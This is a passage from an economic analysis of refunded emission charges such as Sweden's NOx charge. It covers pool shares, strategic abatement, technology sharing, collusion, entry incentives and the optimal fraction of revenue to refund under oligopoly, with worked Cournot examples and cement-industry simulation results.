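The Swedish charge covers few of the country's polluters, but each firm's share of the pool is small because several industries share the same pool. When Fischer wrote, the scheme covered about 250 plants in food, wood, pulp and paper, metals, chemicals, combined heat and power, and waste incineration. No producer had more than roughly 2% of the pool, although some were large firms in industries that may not have been very competitive. At a share of 2%, today's charge of SEK 50 per kilogram is effectively SEK 49.

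A separate pool for each industry would have weakened the charge in industries with few firms. According to Naturvårdsverket, the metal industry had only four production units in the scheme in 2024. Even if each had a different owner, the average effective charge in a pool of their own would have been at most SEK 37.50, and lower if the four differed in size. In the common pool, the whole metal industry produces 0.6% of the energy, so a single company that owned all four units would still face more than 99% of the charge.

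Small plants do little to reduce the shares of large ones. In 2024, 123 of the 415 production units produced less than 50 gigawatt-hours each, and together they can't have made more than about 8% of the energy. If Sweden had excluded them all, a 2% share would have risen to at most 2.2%. Shares stay low because the scheme covers so many industries and therefore includes many large plants.

A broad pool also has drawbacks. Industries with higher typical emission intensities subsidise those with lower ones. The wood industry emitted 0.321 kilograms per megawatt-hour in 2024, against an average of 0.176, so a typical wood-industry plant paid a net charge of about SEK 7 on an extra megawatt-hour, while a typical chemical plant gained about SEK 2. Some of that difference may reflect the fuels each industry burns more than any lack of effort to cut emissions. Fischer adds that the output subsidy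 may suit some industries better than others, since they face different demand and differ in their opportunities to get energy from outside the scheme.

The largest pool share today is harder to determine, because Naturvårdsverket publishes the scheme's output by industry, not by owner. A company with several big heating plants could well be above 2%. Only a very large share would weaken the charge much, though, since even a company with a tenth of the pool would face an effective charge of SEK 45. The Swedish government announced in its autumn 2024 budget bill that it would extend the charge to recovery boilers, which burn the waste liquor from pulp-making. If these join the same pool, the pulp companies' shares will rise and other companies' shares will fall.

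One study offers evidence that market power may matter in Sweden after all. *Diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla, Coria and colleagues, 2014) examined how long plants took to adopt different kinds of equipment for reducing nitrogen oxides. Plants that stood to save more on their net charge were more likely to install post-combustion equipment, which cleans the exhaust gas, but no more likely to install other technologies. The study also found "some indication" that market power in the heat and power industry reduced the incentive to invest in post-combustion equipment.

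We doubt that pool shares explain this. A share of 2% takes only SEK 1 off a charge of SEK 50, and we would be surprised if so small a change affected investment decisions. Heat and power companies often have local market power unrelated to the pool, which might affect their investments in other ways. Some owners may also have combined shares much larger than 2%. In any case, the finding was tentative, and the study's main result is clearer. *Refunded emission payments and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that the refunded charge had a significant effect on the adoption of post-combustion equipment.

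## Timing, shared technology, pacts and entry

So far, each firm has chosen its emission intensity and output at the same time, considering only its own profit. But firms can also install equipment before their rivals decide how much to produce, keep a good abatement technique secret, agree with rivals to abate less, or change their business to enter or avoid the scheme. Most of these responses matter more when few firms share the pool.

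### Committing to cleaner equipment

A firm can change its output from month to month, but once it has bought a cleaner boiler it will probably keep it for years, and its rivals know this. Fischer therefore also modelled two identical Cournot competitors that choose their emission intensities before their outputs. Each firm abates until its marginal cost of abatement, −c′(μ), reaches 9t/16, compared with t/2 when the firms choose intensity and output at the same time.

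To see why, suppose firm 1 commits to an intensity slightly below firm 2's. Let m be firm 1's marginal cost of abatement, with all quantities measured per unit of that small cut.

- Firm 1's cost of making a unit rises by m.
- Firm 1's intensity is now half the cut below the average, so the scheme pays it t × ½ × (1 − h) = t/4 for an extra unit of output. Overall, its marginal cost rises by m − t/4.
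- Firm 2's intensity is now half the cut above the average, so its marginal cost rises by t/4.

With the demand curve P = 100 − Q, a firm in a Cournot duopoly cuts its output by two-thirds of any rise in its own marginal cost and raises it by one-third of any rise in its rival's. Firm 2's output therefore falls by

(2/3)(t/4) − (1/3)(m − t/4) = t/4 − m/3

This raises the price that firm 1 gets for each unit by the same amount. (Firm 1's own output changes too, but a small change there has no effect on its profit, because it was already producing the most profitable quantity.) Firm 1 therefore has two reasons to abate, the effective charge of t/2 and the higher price, and it stops when

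m = t/2 + t/4 − m/3

which gives m = 9t/16. The result is the same for any straight-line demand curve.

Fischer explains the extra abatement as competition for a larger net subsidy, which helps a firm maintain or increase its market share. Her equations suggest a slightly different explanation, that the firm gains because its rival, with a smaller refund, produces less and the price goes up. If a firm starts from t/2 and commits to a little more abatement, both firms' marginal costs rise by t/4 per unit of the cut, so their outputs fall equally and market shares don't change. Beyond that point, the cleaner firm's output falls by more than its rival's.

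A fixed refund rate has no such effect, because firm 1's intensity cannot change firm 2's refund. Each firm then wants to commit to the lowest possible marginal cost, including the charge, so it abates until −c′(μ) = t, as it would if it could not commit.

In the worked example with a charge of 4, commitment lowers intensity from 8 to 7.75, whereas the full charge would lower it to 6, so commitment recovers only an eighth of the lost incentive. Because both firms make the same move, neither gains an advantage, and the extra abatement reduces each firm's profit from 676 to about 667.

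The same steps work for more than two identical firms. With n of them, each abates until its marginal cost is

t(n² − 1)(2n − 1)/(2n³)

With three firms, this is 74% of the charge, compared with 67% when they choose everything at once. With five, it is 86%, compared with 80%. Commitment therefore recovers a larger share of the lost incentive as the number of firms grows, although less of the incentive is lost in the first place.

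The outcome is less clear when firms differ in production costs. Fischer tentatively concludes that, with two firms, commitment makes a firm with more than a third of the output abate more and a firm with less than a third abate less, which narrows the gap in intensity between them. The one-third threshold applies only to a duopoly, where a small firm always faces a large rival. With ten equal firms, commitment still increases abatement even though each firm has only a tenth of the pool.

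All of this requires the firms to sell to the same customers. If two steelworks share a national pool but sell at a world price, neither gains when the other produces less, so each would still abate only until its marginal abatement cost reaches t/2. A firm's commitment to lower emissions must also be credible. Installing new equipment can make it credible, but a firm that lowers emissions by adjusting its burners can reverse the change the following week.

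### Keeping a technique or sharing it

A firm's refund falls when its rivals become cleaner. If firm j lowers its intensity by one unit, it pays t·qⱼ less into the pool, and firm i loses its share of that money, t·hᵢ·qⱼ. In the three-firm example, where each firm makes 100 units and the charge is 4, a one-unit cut in one firm's intensity costs each of the others 133.

Suppose a new technique lowers intensity by Δ. A firm that uses it alone saves t·q(1 − h)Δ. If every firm uses it, the average intensity also falls by Δ, so μᵢ − μ̄ stays the same for each firm and no firm's net payment changes. The table shows how net positions change in the three-firm example if Δ is 1 and the technique costs nothing to install.

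| Firms using the technique | Change for each user | Change for each non-user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +267 | −133 |
| 2 | +133 | −267 |
| 3 | 0 | none left |

A firm is 267 better off with the technique than without it, whatever the others do, so each has a reason to adopt it. But the inventor's gain disappears as the others adopt it too. Under a charge without refunds, every user would save 400, however many rivals also used it.

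The refund therefore makes it costly for an inventor to give a technique away. It also means that a joint research programme saves the industry as a whole nothing on the charge, however many firms there are, because the industry's net payments always add up to zero. The cost of helping one rival, though, depends on the number of firms. A firm with 0.5% of the pool, about the average in Sweden, loses only 0.5% of what the rival no longer pays in charges, so it has little reason to keep the technique secret.

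Firms still benefit from sharing a technique that makes their existing abatement cheaper, since it saves real costs without affecting the refund. Fischer argues that widespread innovation lowers the value of refunds as well as firms' payments, which reduces the reward for innovating. But she notes that refunding can also raise the cost of complying with the policy, which makes cheaper methods more valuable.

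If the inventor can patent the technique, licence fees can replace much of the lost saving. Each of the other two firms would pay up to 267 a year for a licence. Each licence reduces the inventor's refund by 133, so selling it is still profitable. With both licences sold, the inventor collects 533 in fees, and its net payment is the same as before the invention. Under a plain charge it could have made 1,200, from its own saving of 400 and two licences at 400 each. With n equal firms, the inventor's reward under the refunded charge is (1 − 1/n)² of its reward under a plain charge, which is 44% with three firms and 81% with ten.

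An equipment maker outside the pool has no refund to lose, so it could sell the technique to all three firms for about 267 each and make 800. The problem is therefore worst for know-how that a polluting firm develops itself and cannot easily patent, such as a better way of running a boiler.

Research on technology adoption under refunding doesn't test this directly, but it finds the same dependence on pool shares. *On Refunding of Emission Taxes and Technology Diffusion* (Coria and Mohlin, 2017) compares how an abatement technology spreads under a plain emission tax and a refunded one. In their model, refunding can speed up adoption if firms don't try to influence the size of the refund. If they do, adoption may be faster or slower than under the plain tax.

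Refunding could encourage a firm to adopt the technology because it keeps output high, and a firm that makes more units saves more from the same cut in intensity. In the competitive example, output was 72 with the refund and 48 without it, which makes a given cut worth 50% more. A large pool share works against this, because a firm with share h keeps only 1 − h of the saving. If the refund still raised output by half, the two effects would balance at a pool share of a third. Above that, a firm would have less reason to adopt the technology than under a plain charge.

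Coria and Mohlin also find that the effects of refunding fade as the industry gets cleaner, so refunding may not keep giving firms a stronger incentive to upgrade than a plain tax would. This makes sense because the refund per unit, which supports output, falls in proportion to average emission intensity. They conclude that the result depends heavily on the industry's existing technologies and market structure.

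In *Refunding Emissions Taxes*, Bontems (2018) also reads the literature as showing that refunding can encourage adoption when firms can't influence the refund. His own model assumes a fixed number of firms that take prices as given, so it doesn't show what large firms would do. He also cites a 2009 study in which Sterner and Turnheim concluded that Sweden's high charge, made possible by the refund, had significantly encouraged innovation and lowered emission intensity.

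In Sweden, Bonilla Londoño and colleagues found that the refunded charge sped up the adoption of post-combustion equipment considerably more in counties with strict emission standards, so part of the effect may come from combining the two policies. Because each firm's share of the Swedish pool is so small, the Swedish experience is reassuring about refunding in large pools but provides little evidence on whether three or four firms would share what they know.

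### Pacts, mergers and common owners

In the licensing example, the two firms that buy the technique end up 267 worse off than if nobody had invented it. Buying is each firm's best choice given what the others do, but all the firms would save money if they could agree not to compete on cleanliness.

Fischer doesn't model collusion, but the formula for a single firm's effective charge extends directly to a group of firms that make decisions jointly. If their combined pool share is S, the group's effective charge is t(1 − S). A pact that covers the whole industry therefore faces no effective charge, just as a monopolist would.

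Suppose three identical firms have the abatement costs from the worked example and each makes 100 units. Acting alone, each cuts its emissions by 2.67 per unit of output, at a cost of 356 a year. Because the firms are equally clean, each one's net payment is zero whether or not they all abate. If they agree not to abate, each pays 4,000 into the pool, gets 4,000 back and saves the 356. Total emissions rise from 2,200 to 3,000, the level without any policy.

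Each firm would be tempted to cheat. If one abates by 2.67 while the others keep to the pact, it gains 356 after paying for the abatement, and the others lose 356 each. The others could respond by abating again, which would leave every firm where it started. The pact might therefore survive if the firms expect to deal with each other for a long time and can spot cheating quickly. Public emissions data would make cheating easier to spot, though regulators have good reasons to publish it anyway.

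A pact between only two of the three firms is less attractive. Together they have two-thirds of the pool, so their effective charge falls from 2.67 to 1.33, and they halve their abatement, which leaves each of them 89 better off. The third firm gains 356 without doing anything, because the other two now pay more into the pool. It would gain the same by joining them in an industry-wide pact, so it has no reason to join.

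Customers also have little reason to complain. Unlike a price cartel, which raises prices, a pact against abatement lowers production costs and may lower prices. The pact harms people exposed to the pollution, so a competition authority that looks only for higher prices could miss it.

A merger has the same effect permanently and doesn't require the firms to trust each other. If two of the three identical firms merge, the average effective charge, weighted by output, falls from 2.67 to 1.78. An authority that considers only the product market might see no problem. For example, if the two steelworks that share a national pool merge, steel customers can still buy from the rest of the world, but the emission charge stops working.

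Partial ownership has a smaller effect. Suppose firm A owns a fraction k of firm B and counts that fraction of B's profits as its own. When A emits one more unit, it pays t, gets h_A·t back directly, and benefits from k times the h_B·t that B receives. A's effective charge is then

t(1 − h_A − k·h_B)

If A owns 30% of B in the three-firm example, A's effective charge is 2.27 instead of 2.67. If the same investors owned equal stakes in all three firms and the managers maximised those investors' total return, the effective charge would be zero. Managers may not do this, so regulators have less reason to worry about scattered shareholdings than about mergers.

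### Staying out and getting in

Dirty firms can also avoid the charge by staying outside the scheme, and clean firms can profit by joining. Fischer shows that, when pool shares are small, a dirty firm would pay up to t(μᵢ − μ̄) per unit of output to stay out, and a clean firm would pay up to t(μ̄ − μᵢ) to join. With a charge t of 4 and an average intensity μ̄ of 6, a firm with an intensity of 8 would pay up to 8 per unit of output to stay out, and a firm with an intensity of 4 would pay up to the same amount to join. This spending is wasteful for society if it only changes who qualifies.

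The formula understates the benefit of staying out because it takes a firm's intensity as given, while an exempt firm can also stop abating. In the competitive example, a firm with average intensity has a net payment of zero, but it spends 8 per unit on abatement, which it could save outside the scheme. Even some firms whose refunds exceed their charges might therefore prefer an exemption.

Sweden's scheme originally covered boilers that produced more than 50 gigawatt-hours a year. According to Fischer, who cites a government report, several plants then kept boilers at 48–49 gigawatt-hours. They had an incentive to do so, because a boiler that crossed the threshold owed the charge, then SEK 40 per kilogram, on all its emissions. If a boiler emitted 0.1 kilograms per megawatt-hour more than the average, reaching 50 gigawatt-hours would have cost its owner about SEK 200,000 a year, plus the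 cost of measuring emissions.

This is only weak evidence of avoidance, because Fischer doesn't say how many boilers would have been just below 50 gigawatt-hours without the charge. A better test would compare clean and dirty boilers. If plants were responding to the net payment, dirty boilers should have gathered just below the threshold and some clean ones just above it. Sweden lowered the threshold to 40 gigawatt-hours in 1995 and 25 in 1997, which made avoidance harder for those plants but gave smaller ones the same incentive.

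The American programme for phasing out leaded petrol had the opposite problem. Fischer notes that producers had an incentive to add a little lead to unleaded petrol so that it qualified for credits. Small firms also began to mix leaded petrol with fuel alcohol. In 1985 the standard fell to 0.50 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. A firm that mixed nine gallons of petrol that just met the standard with one gallon of alcohol got ten gallons with 0.45 grams each, and could sell half a gram of credit. By the end of 1985 about 600 blenders had joined a programme the government had designed for fewer than 200 refineries. Alcohol raises the octane rating of petrol, but there was a cheaper additive for that purpose.

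The damage from such entry depends on what the policy fixes. Suppose newcomers with no emissions register 300 units of output in the three-firm scheme, perhaps of a product that barely competes with the original one. Under a refunded charge of 4, average intensity falls from 6 to 3 and the refund falls from 24 to 12 per unit of output, while the original firms still pay the charge. Their pool shares also fall from a third to a sixth, so their effective charge rises from 2.67 to 3.33. If the newcomers take nearly the whole pool, the original firms face almost a plain charge, and the newcomers collect nearly all the revenue.

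Under a tradable performance standard of 6, the same newcomers would earn 1,800 credits. The standard already allows the original firms to emit 1,800, so with those credits they could emit 3,600. They would emit only 3,000 without any abatement, so the price of a credit would fall to zero and abatement would stop. A cap on total emissions with permits allocated by output avoids this because the number of permits is fixed, and newcomers only reduce the original firms' share of the free permits. Fischer concludes that entry can defeat the purpose of a performance standard, whereas under the other two policies it mainly defeats the purpose of the refund.

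These newcomers join mainly to collect money from the scheme. A refund can also attract too many genuine producers, because it makes the industry more profitable than a plain charge does. Suppose the firms in the worked example compete as in the Cournot model and each has a fixed cost of 144 a year. Three firms can cover their fixed costs under a plain charge of 4, and five can with the refund. The two extra firms raise total output from about 57 to 62 and leave emissions at roughly 420, but they add 288 in fixed costs. Much of what they sell replaces sales by the other three.

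Economists have proposed an entry fee for this reason. In *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas considered combining a licence fee with an emission tax when the number of firms can change. They found that without a fee, the best tax could be higher than marginal damage, presumably because a high tax also discourages excess entry. Bontems reports that Cato extended this case to refunded taxes in 2010, arguing that the regulator needs an entry tax or licence to prevent the refund from attracting too many firms. In the example, an annual fee of 100 would keep the number of firms at three, because a fourth would earn only about 84 after its fixed cost, while each of the three earns about 221.

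But a fee that keeps firms out also keeps pool shares high, which weakens the charge. A regulator that limits entry to avoid duplicated fixed costs would need a higher charge, or a different refund rule, to get the same abatement from the firms that remain.

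## When market power makes the output subsidy useful

A competitive industry that pays an emission charge equal to marginal damage, with no refund, already produces the right amount, so any extra output that a refund causes is wasteful. In an industry with few sellers, the same charge leaves output too low because firms hold back production to keep prices up. Subsidising output can then do some good, and the government has to decide how much of the revenue to return.

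### Why few firms make too little

Suppose three identical firms compete as in the Cournot model, with the costs and demand of the worked example and no emission charge. Each sells 20 units at a price of 40, and a unit costs 20 to make. Some customers would pay almost 40 for another unit, about 20 more than it costs to make. But selling it would lower the price by 1 on each of the 20 units the firm already sells, so no firm gains by making it. The three firms therefore make 60 units in total, whereas a competitive industry would make 80.

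The markup, m, is the price minus what an extra unit costs the firm, including any net charge. In the Cournot model, it equals the firm's output times the amount by which an extra unit lowers the price. Here that is 20 × 1 = 20.

Firms that don't pay for the damage from their pollution produce too much, and firms with market power produce too little, so the two errors partly cancel. An emission charge corrects only the overproduction. James Buchanan made this point in a 1969 article that economists still treat as classic. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, he argued that governments should make firms pay for the full damage only in "situations of competition", because further cuts in a concentrated industry's output can harm society more than the lower pollution helps it.

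In the worked example, a monopolist facing no charge sells 40 units at a price of 60, a markup of 40. Each unit also causes damage of 40 (10 units of emissions at 4 each). Because the markup equals the damage, 40 units is the efficient output if the monopolist cannot abate. A charge of 4 per unit of emissions would cut output to 20 and welfare from 800 to 600.

If the monopolist can abate, the same charge raises welfare to 864. Making the original 40 units more cleanly adds 320, and the fall in output from 40 to 24 subtracts 256. Buchanan's objection is therefore strongest where firms can cut emissions only by producing less. Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann replied in 1984 that the gains from a charge would probably be much larger than the losses from market power.

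A government could also set a plain charge below marginal damage. With three firms, the best plain charge is about 3.1, which produces welfare of 1,106, compared with 1,080 at a charge of 4. No plain charge reaches the efficient outcome, which is worth 1,152, because a lower charge raises output but also weakens the incentive to abate. If firms can enter freely, the result from Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas means that setting the charge below marginal damage may itself be wrong. Fischer argues that the government needs two tools because there are two problems, too much pollution and too little output.

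### Choosing how much to refund

Gersbach and Requate (2004), in *Emission taxes and optimal refunding schemes*, study how a government should refund an emission charge by market share. As Bontems notes, they allow the government to return only part of the revenue, so it can choose both the level of the charge and the fraction returned. Like Fischer, they find that refunding is harmful under perfect competition. When firms have market power, however, the output subsidy from the refund pushes output towards the efficient level. They show that, with identical firms, a scheme that pays for itself can reach the efficient outcome if the marginal damage from pollution exceeds the marginal distortion from market power.

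The right fraction of revenue to refund follows from the incentives of a firm in a shared pool. Suppose the government refunds a fraction β of the revenue in proportion to output and keeps the rest. The pool has n identical firms, so each has a share of 1/n.

Emitting one more unit costs a firm t and raises its refund by βt/n. It therefore abates until −c′(μ) = t(1 − β/n). Efficient abatement requires this to equal D, which gives the charge:

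t = D/(1 − β/n)

Producing one more unit costs the firm c(μ) + tμ and brings in a refund of βtμ. (The extra unit doesn't change the average intensity, because all the firms are equally clean.) The firm adds its markup, so the price is

P = c(μ) + t(1 − β)μ + m

The efficient price is c(μ) + Dμ. The two are equal when

t(1 − β)μ = Dμ − m

So the net charge on a unit of output should be the damage from that unit minus the markup, because customers already pay the markup.

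Let R be the markup divided by the damage per unit, m/(Dμ), with both measured at the efficient outcome. Dividing the last equation by Dμ gives (t/D)(1 − β) = 1 − R. Substituting the formula for t and solving for β gives

β = R/(1 − (1 − R)/n)

With five firms and a markup of half the damage, β = 0.5/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.56, and t is 1.125D. The government returns slightly more than half of the revenue because the charge is above marginal damage. Returning exactly half would leave a net charge of 0.5625Dμ on each unit of output, when it should be 0.5Dμ.

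In the worked example, the efficient outcome is 48 units at an intensity of 6, so the damage per unit is 24. The markup at that outcome equals each firm's output, 48/n.

| Firms | Markup at the efficient outcome | R | Fraction to return (β) | Charge (t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 100% | 8.00 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.67 | 75% | 5.33 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 0.40 | 45% | 4.40 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.20 | 22% | 4.09 |
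| Very many | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 | 4.00 |

The last row is the competitive case, in which the government should return nothing. If two of the three firms merged and the merged firm had the same costs as the third, the government would have to return everything instead of 75% and raise the charge by half.

For three firms, the right combination compares with simpler policies as follows.

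| | No policy | Charge of 4, no refund | Charge of 4, all refunded | Charge of 6, all refunded | Charge of 5.33, 75% refunded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission intensity | 10 | 6 | 7.33 | 6 | 6 |
| Price | 40 | 64 | 42.7 | 46 | 52 |
| Output | 60 | 36 | 57.3 | 54 | 48 |
| Emissions | 600 | 216 | 420 | 324 | 288 |
| Welfare | 600 | 1,080 | 1,057 | 1,134 | 1,152 |

The plain charge makes each unit as clean as it should be, but output is 12 units too low. Refunding the whole charge without raising it is slightly worse, because the firms abate too little and produce too much. Raising the charge to 6 corrects the abatement and leaves output only 6 units too high. Market power alone is therefore not enough to make a full refund better than none. In this example, the regulator also has to raise the charge to offset the firms' shares of the refund pool.

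### When full refunding is right

Under full refunding, the net charge on output is zero and the price is c(μ) + m. This equals the efficient price only if the markup equals the damage per unit (R = 1). Customers then pay as much per unit as they would under a plain charge in a competitive industry, but the firms keep the markup as profit. The two firms in the example meet this condition only because of the numbers chosen.

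A government may have to choose between a full refund and none, for instance because industry won't accept a partial one. If demand is a straight line and the charge is high enough to produce efficient abatement in each case, a full refund is better when R is above one half. This is because output is too low by an amount proportional to R without a refund, and too high by an amount proportional to 1 − R with a full refund. With three firms, R is 0.67 and a full refund is better, as the table shows. With five, R is 0.40, and welfare is 1,120 with no refund, compared with 1,080 with a full refund.

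When R is above 1, even a full refund leaves output too low, and the formula gives a β above 1. Suppose there are two firms and marginal damage is only 2. The efficient outcome is then 62 units at an intensity of 8. The markup would be 31 and the damage per unit 16, so R is about 1.94. To reach this outcome, the government would have to charge about 5.9 and pay out 132% of the revenue, with the extra 930 coming from other taxes. If it set the charge at 4 and refunded exactly what it collected, the firms would still abate by the right amount but would make only 52 units.

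Gersbach and Requate's condition follows from the government's net revenue per unit of output, Dμ − m, which is positive only if the damage per unit exceeds the markup. The condition can fail even in a very dirty industry if the markup is larger than the damage. A government that subsidised such an industry from general taxation would lose the political advantage of a scheme that pays for itself.

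The rule also needs at least two firms. A monopolist gets back the fraction β of everything it pays, so the charge and the refund amount to a single net charge on emissions. Any combination that makes the monopolist abate efficiently also imposes a net charge of Dμ on each unit of output, on top of its markup. To correct its output as well, the government would need a subsidy that doesn't depend on the monopolist's own payments.

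### What the government would have to know

To choose β, the government needs to estimate the markup at an outcome that doesn't exist yet. In the Cournot model the markup is

m = P/(nη)

where η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If five firms sell at a price of 100 and η is 2, the markup is 10. With damage of 20 per unit, R is 0.5 and the government should return about 56% of the revenue. If η is really 1, the markup is 20, R is 1, and it should return everything. Moderate uncertainty about demand can therefore change the answer a lot.

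A small number of firms doesn't always mean a large markup, either. Requate (2005), in *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition*, surveyed models ranging from monopoly to firms that compete on price. In the standard model of price competition, two firms with identical products and costs undercut each other until neither has a markup. R is then zero, although each firm has half the pool. R is also zero for two steelworks that share a national pool but sell at a world price. They have no markup for a subsidy to correct, so the refund would only weaken the charge and cause overproduction.

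Economists can use past prices and costs to estimate some of what the government needs to know to set the charge and refund. *Pass-Through in a Concentrated Industry* uses estimates of how American cement firms pass on their costs to analyse both carbon regulation and a proposed merger of two large producers, Holcim and Lafarge. The government would have to repeat such work from time to time, because the right charge and refund change with mergers, new products and imports.

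The formula also assumes identical firms. When firms differ in size, a single charge and a single fraction can't give all of them the right incentives.

### Rules other than a fixed fraction

*Emission Taxes and the Design of Refunding Schemes* (2000), an earlier version of Gersbach and Requate's paper, shows that a universally applicable refund rule has to be linear in market shares. An extra percentage point of the market must earn a firm the same additional fraction of the pool, whatever the firm's size. Such a rule can't pay large firms more for each extra point, even though their higher markups might lead a government to consider paying them more than their share of the pool.

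With three or more firms, only a linear rule (leaving aside some mathematical oddities) pays out the same total however the firms divide the market. Suppose instead that each firm received a fraction of the pool equal to the square of its market share. Three equal firms would together receive a third of the pool, but firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20% would receive 38%, so the government could not say in advance what fraction it would return.

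A linear rule can still return all the revenue without returning all of it by output, if it includes an equal payment to every firm. With identical firms, the government can divide a fraction R of the revenue by output and the rest equally. Each firm then gets back 1/n of any extra payment it makes, so the charge has to be D/(1 − 1/n). For the three firms in the example, the charge is 6 and raises 1,728. The government returns two-thirds of this by output and the remaining 576 as three payments of 192. The firms still abate to an intensity of 6 and make 48 units, but as a group they pay nothing on net. The industry could accept this more easily than a scheme in which the government keeps a quarter of the revenue. But paying firms just for being in the scheme would also encourage excess entry.

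Another complication arises when firms invest in cleaner equipment before they compete. Suppose firms choose a boiler years ahead and can later adjust how they run it. They decide how much to invest in the boiler, how much to abate from day to day, and how much to produce. All three decisions affect welfare, but the regulator has only two tools, the charge and the fraction returned. As in the commitment model, the investment also has a strategic purpose, so a charge that is right for day-to-day abatement may lead to the wrong investment.

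In the 2000 version, Gersbach and Requate assume that governments can't make refunds depend on investment. If emissions are proportional to output once a firm has chosen its equipment, refunding by market share can still be efficient, since only two decisions remain. If firms can also abate in the short term, such refunding can achieve only a second-best outcome, the best available when efficiency is out of reach. The published paper adds a third tool by letting the refund depend on each firm's share of the industry's investment as well as its market share, which makes the efficient outcome possible again.

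We doubt this would be easy in practice. A new boiler may cut emissions, save fuel and increase capacity all at once, and firms would want to classify as much of its cost as possible as investment in cleaner technology. The regulator would have to decide how much of the cost to count.

### The American cement industry

The best evidence on how much market power matters in a real industry comes from simulations of American cement, which has large emissions and few sellers in each regional market. *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2016) models carbon regulation in this industry. Coastal markets are open to imports while inland ones mostly aren't, so comparing them can separate the effect of market power from that of leakage, at least roughly.

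In the model, firms decide whether to enter or leave a market and how much capacity to build, taking account of what their rivals will do. They then choose output each year within that capacity. In the working paper of the same title, Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013) estimated the model using 25 years of industry data from a period with no limit on carbon emissions, then simulated how firms would respond to a limit. They considered damage from carbon dioxide of about $5 to $65 a ton.

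They compared four policies. Under auctioning, firms buy all their permits, which in this model is equivalent to a plain carbon tax. Under grandfathering, firms receive free permits based on past production. Under output-based allocation, free permits depend on current production. The fourth policy combines auctioning with a border tax on the carbon content of imports.

When the carbon price equals the damage from emissions, all four policies reduce welfare at prices below $40 a ton. Auctioning does worst, with a loss of $18 billion at $30 a ton. Output-based allocation does substantially better, and both it and the border tax raise welfare at prices above $40. At high prices, the border tax does better than output-based allocation because it deals with imports more directly. Grandfathering slows the exit of firms but doesn't encourage them to produce, so it still causes substantial losses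 at prices below $60.

The losses are large partly because the industry becomes more concentrated. Firms that pay for all their permits close plants and cut capacity, which gives the remaining firms more market power. In the 2013 version, a carbon price of $21 has a negligible effect on welfare when capacity is held fixed, but auctioning causes a loss of more than $1 billion when firms can adjust their capacity. The three-firm table above leaves out this effect, so it may understate the harm from a plain charge in an industry where firms can leave.

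The study also finds that, with damage of $45 a ton, the best plain carbon price is $15 in inland markets and $5 in coastal ones. A border tax raises the coastal price to $25, which is higher than the inland price because coastal markets are more competitive.

We can roughly estimate R from these prices. If firms couldn't change their emissions per ton of cement, the best plain charge would be D(1 − R), the damage minus the markup. A best price of $15 inland then implies an R of about two-thirds, and $25 on the coast implies about 0.44. By the rule of thumb above, a full refund would be better than none inland and slightly worse on the coast, if a border tax dealt with imports. Without a border tax, the $5 price implies that the best subsidy for coastal output is almost 90% of the damage, for market power and leakage together. We put little weight on the exact fractions, because the simulated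 prices also reflect entry, exit and investment, which the formula ignores.

The study supports Buchanan's argument more than Oates and Strassmann's, but cement suits his argument unusually well because the industry has high emissions, strong regional market power and, on the coast, competition from imports. The study also leaves out local pollutants such as particulates and sulphur dioxide. Counting them would increase the benefit of making less cement and so weaken the case for supporting output.

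The output-based allocation in the study works like a fixed refund rate, so the simulations show the benefit of subsidising output in a concentrated industry but not the weaker incentive to abate that a shared pool would bring. With a fixed rate, the charge could stay at D, and the right fraction to return would be R.

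## Refund rules that restore the full charge

A firm that shares a pool with a few others gets back a fraction h of what it pays, so a charge of t is effectively only t(1 − h). Other refund rules can avoid this reduction. We compare them on four tests: whether each firm faces the full charge, how much the refund supports output, whether the refunds add up to the revenue, and whether firms gain by sharing a cleaner technique. When an industry has its own scheme, no rule can fully pass both of the last two tests. If refunds always equal revenue, the industry's net payments always total zero, so they can't fall when every firm adopts the technique.

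### A fixed rate against a shared pool

Fischer compares a shared pool with a fixed refund rate that pays out as much as the charge raises. Suppose two Cournot competitors face demand P = 100 − Q. Before abatement, firm 1's unit cost is 30 and firm 2's is 20. Abatement costs each firm (10 − μ)²/2 per unit of output, where μ is its emissions per unit of output, and the charge is 4 per unit of emissions.

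Under the fixed rate, both firms abate until 10 − μ = 4, which gives an intensity of 6 and an abatement cost of 8 per unit. Each unit incurs a charge of 24 and earns a refund of 24, so the cost of an extra unit is 38 for firm 1 and 28 for firm 2. Firm 1 therefore makes (100 − 2 × 38 + 28)/3 = 17.3 units, and firm 2 makes 27.3.

Under the pool, a firm's share determines its effective charge, which affects its costs, and its costs in turn affect its share. The two firms' outputs and intensities therefore have to be solved together. Firm i abates until 10 − μᵢ = 4(1 − hᵢ), and an extra unit costs it

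cᵢ + (10 − μᵢ)²/2 + 4(μᵢ − μ̄)(1 − hᵢ)

where cᵢ is its cost before abatement. The solution gives firm 1 39.8% of the output. (The formula for market shares in Fischer's 2003 working paper leaves out a factor of two. It would put firm 1's share under the fixed rate at 28%, when the correct figure is 39%.)

The last column of the table shows the results when the pool's charge is high enough to bring average intensity back to 6. The welfare figures use damage of 4 per unit of emissions.

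| | Fixed rate, charge of 4 | Pool, charge of 4 | Pool, charge of 8.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective charge, firm 1 | 4 | 2.41 | 5.09 |
| Effective charge, firm 2 | 4 | 1.59 | 3.29 |
| Average emission intensity | 6 | 8.08 | 6 |
| Output of firm 1 | 17.3 | 19.4 | 17.6 |
| Output of firm 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 27.3 |
| Total output | 44.7 | 48.8 | 44.9 |
| Emissions | 268 | 395 | 270 |
| Abatement cost per unit of output | 8.00 | 1.92 | 8.39 |
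| Welfare | 973 | 847 | 953 |

At the same charge, the pool raises output by 9% and emissions by 47%. Most of the extra emissions come from dirtier production, and the rest from higher output.

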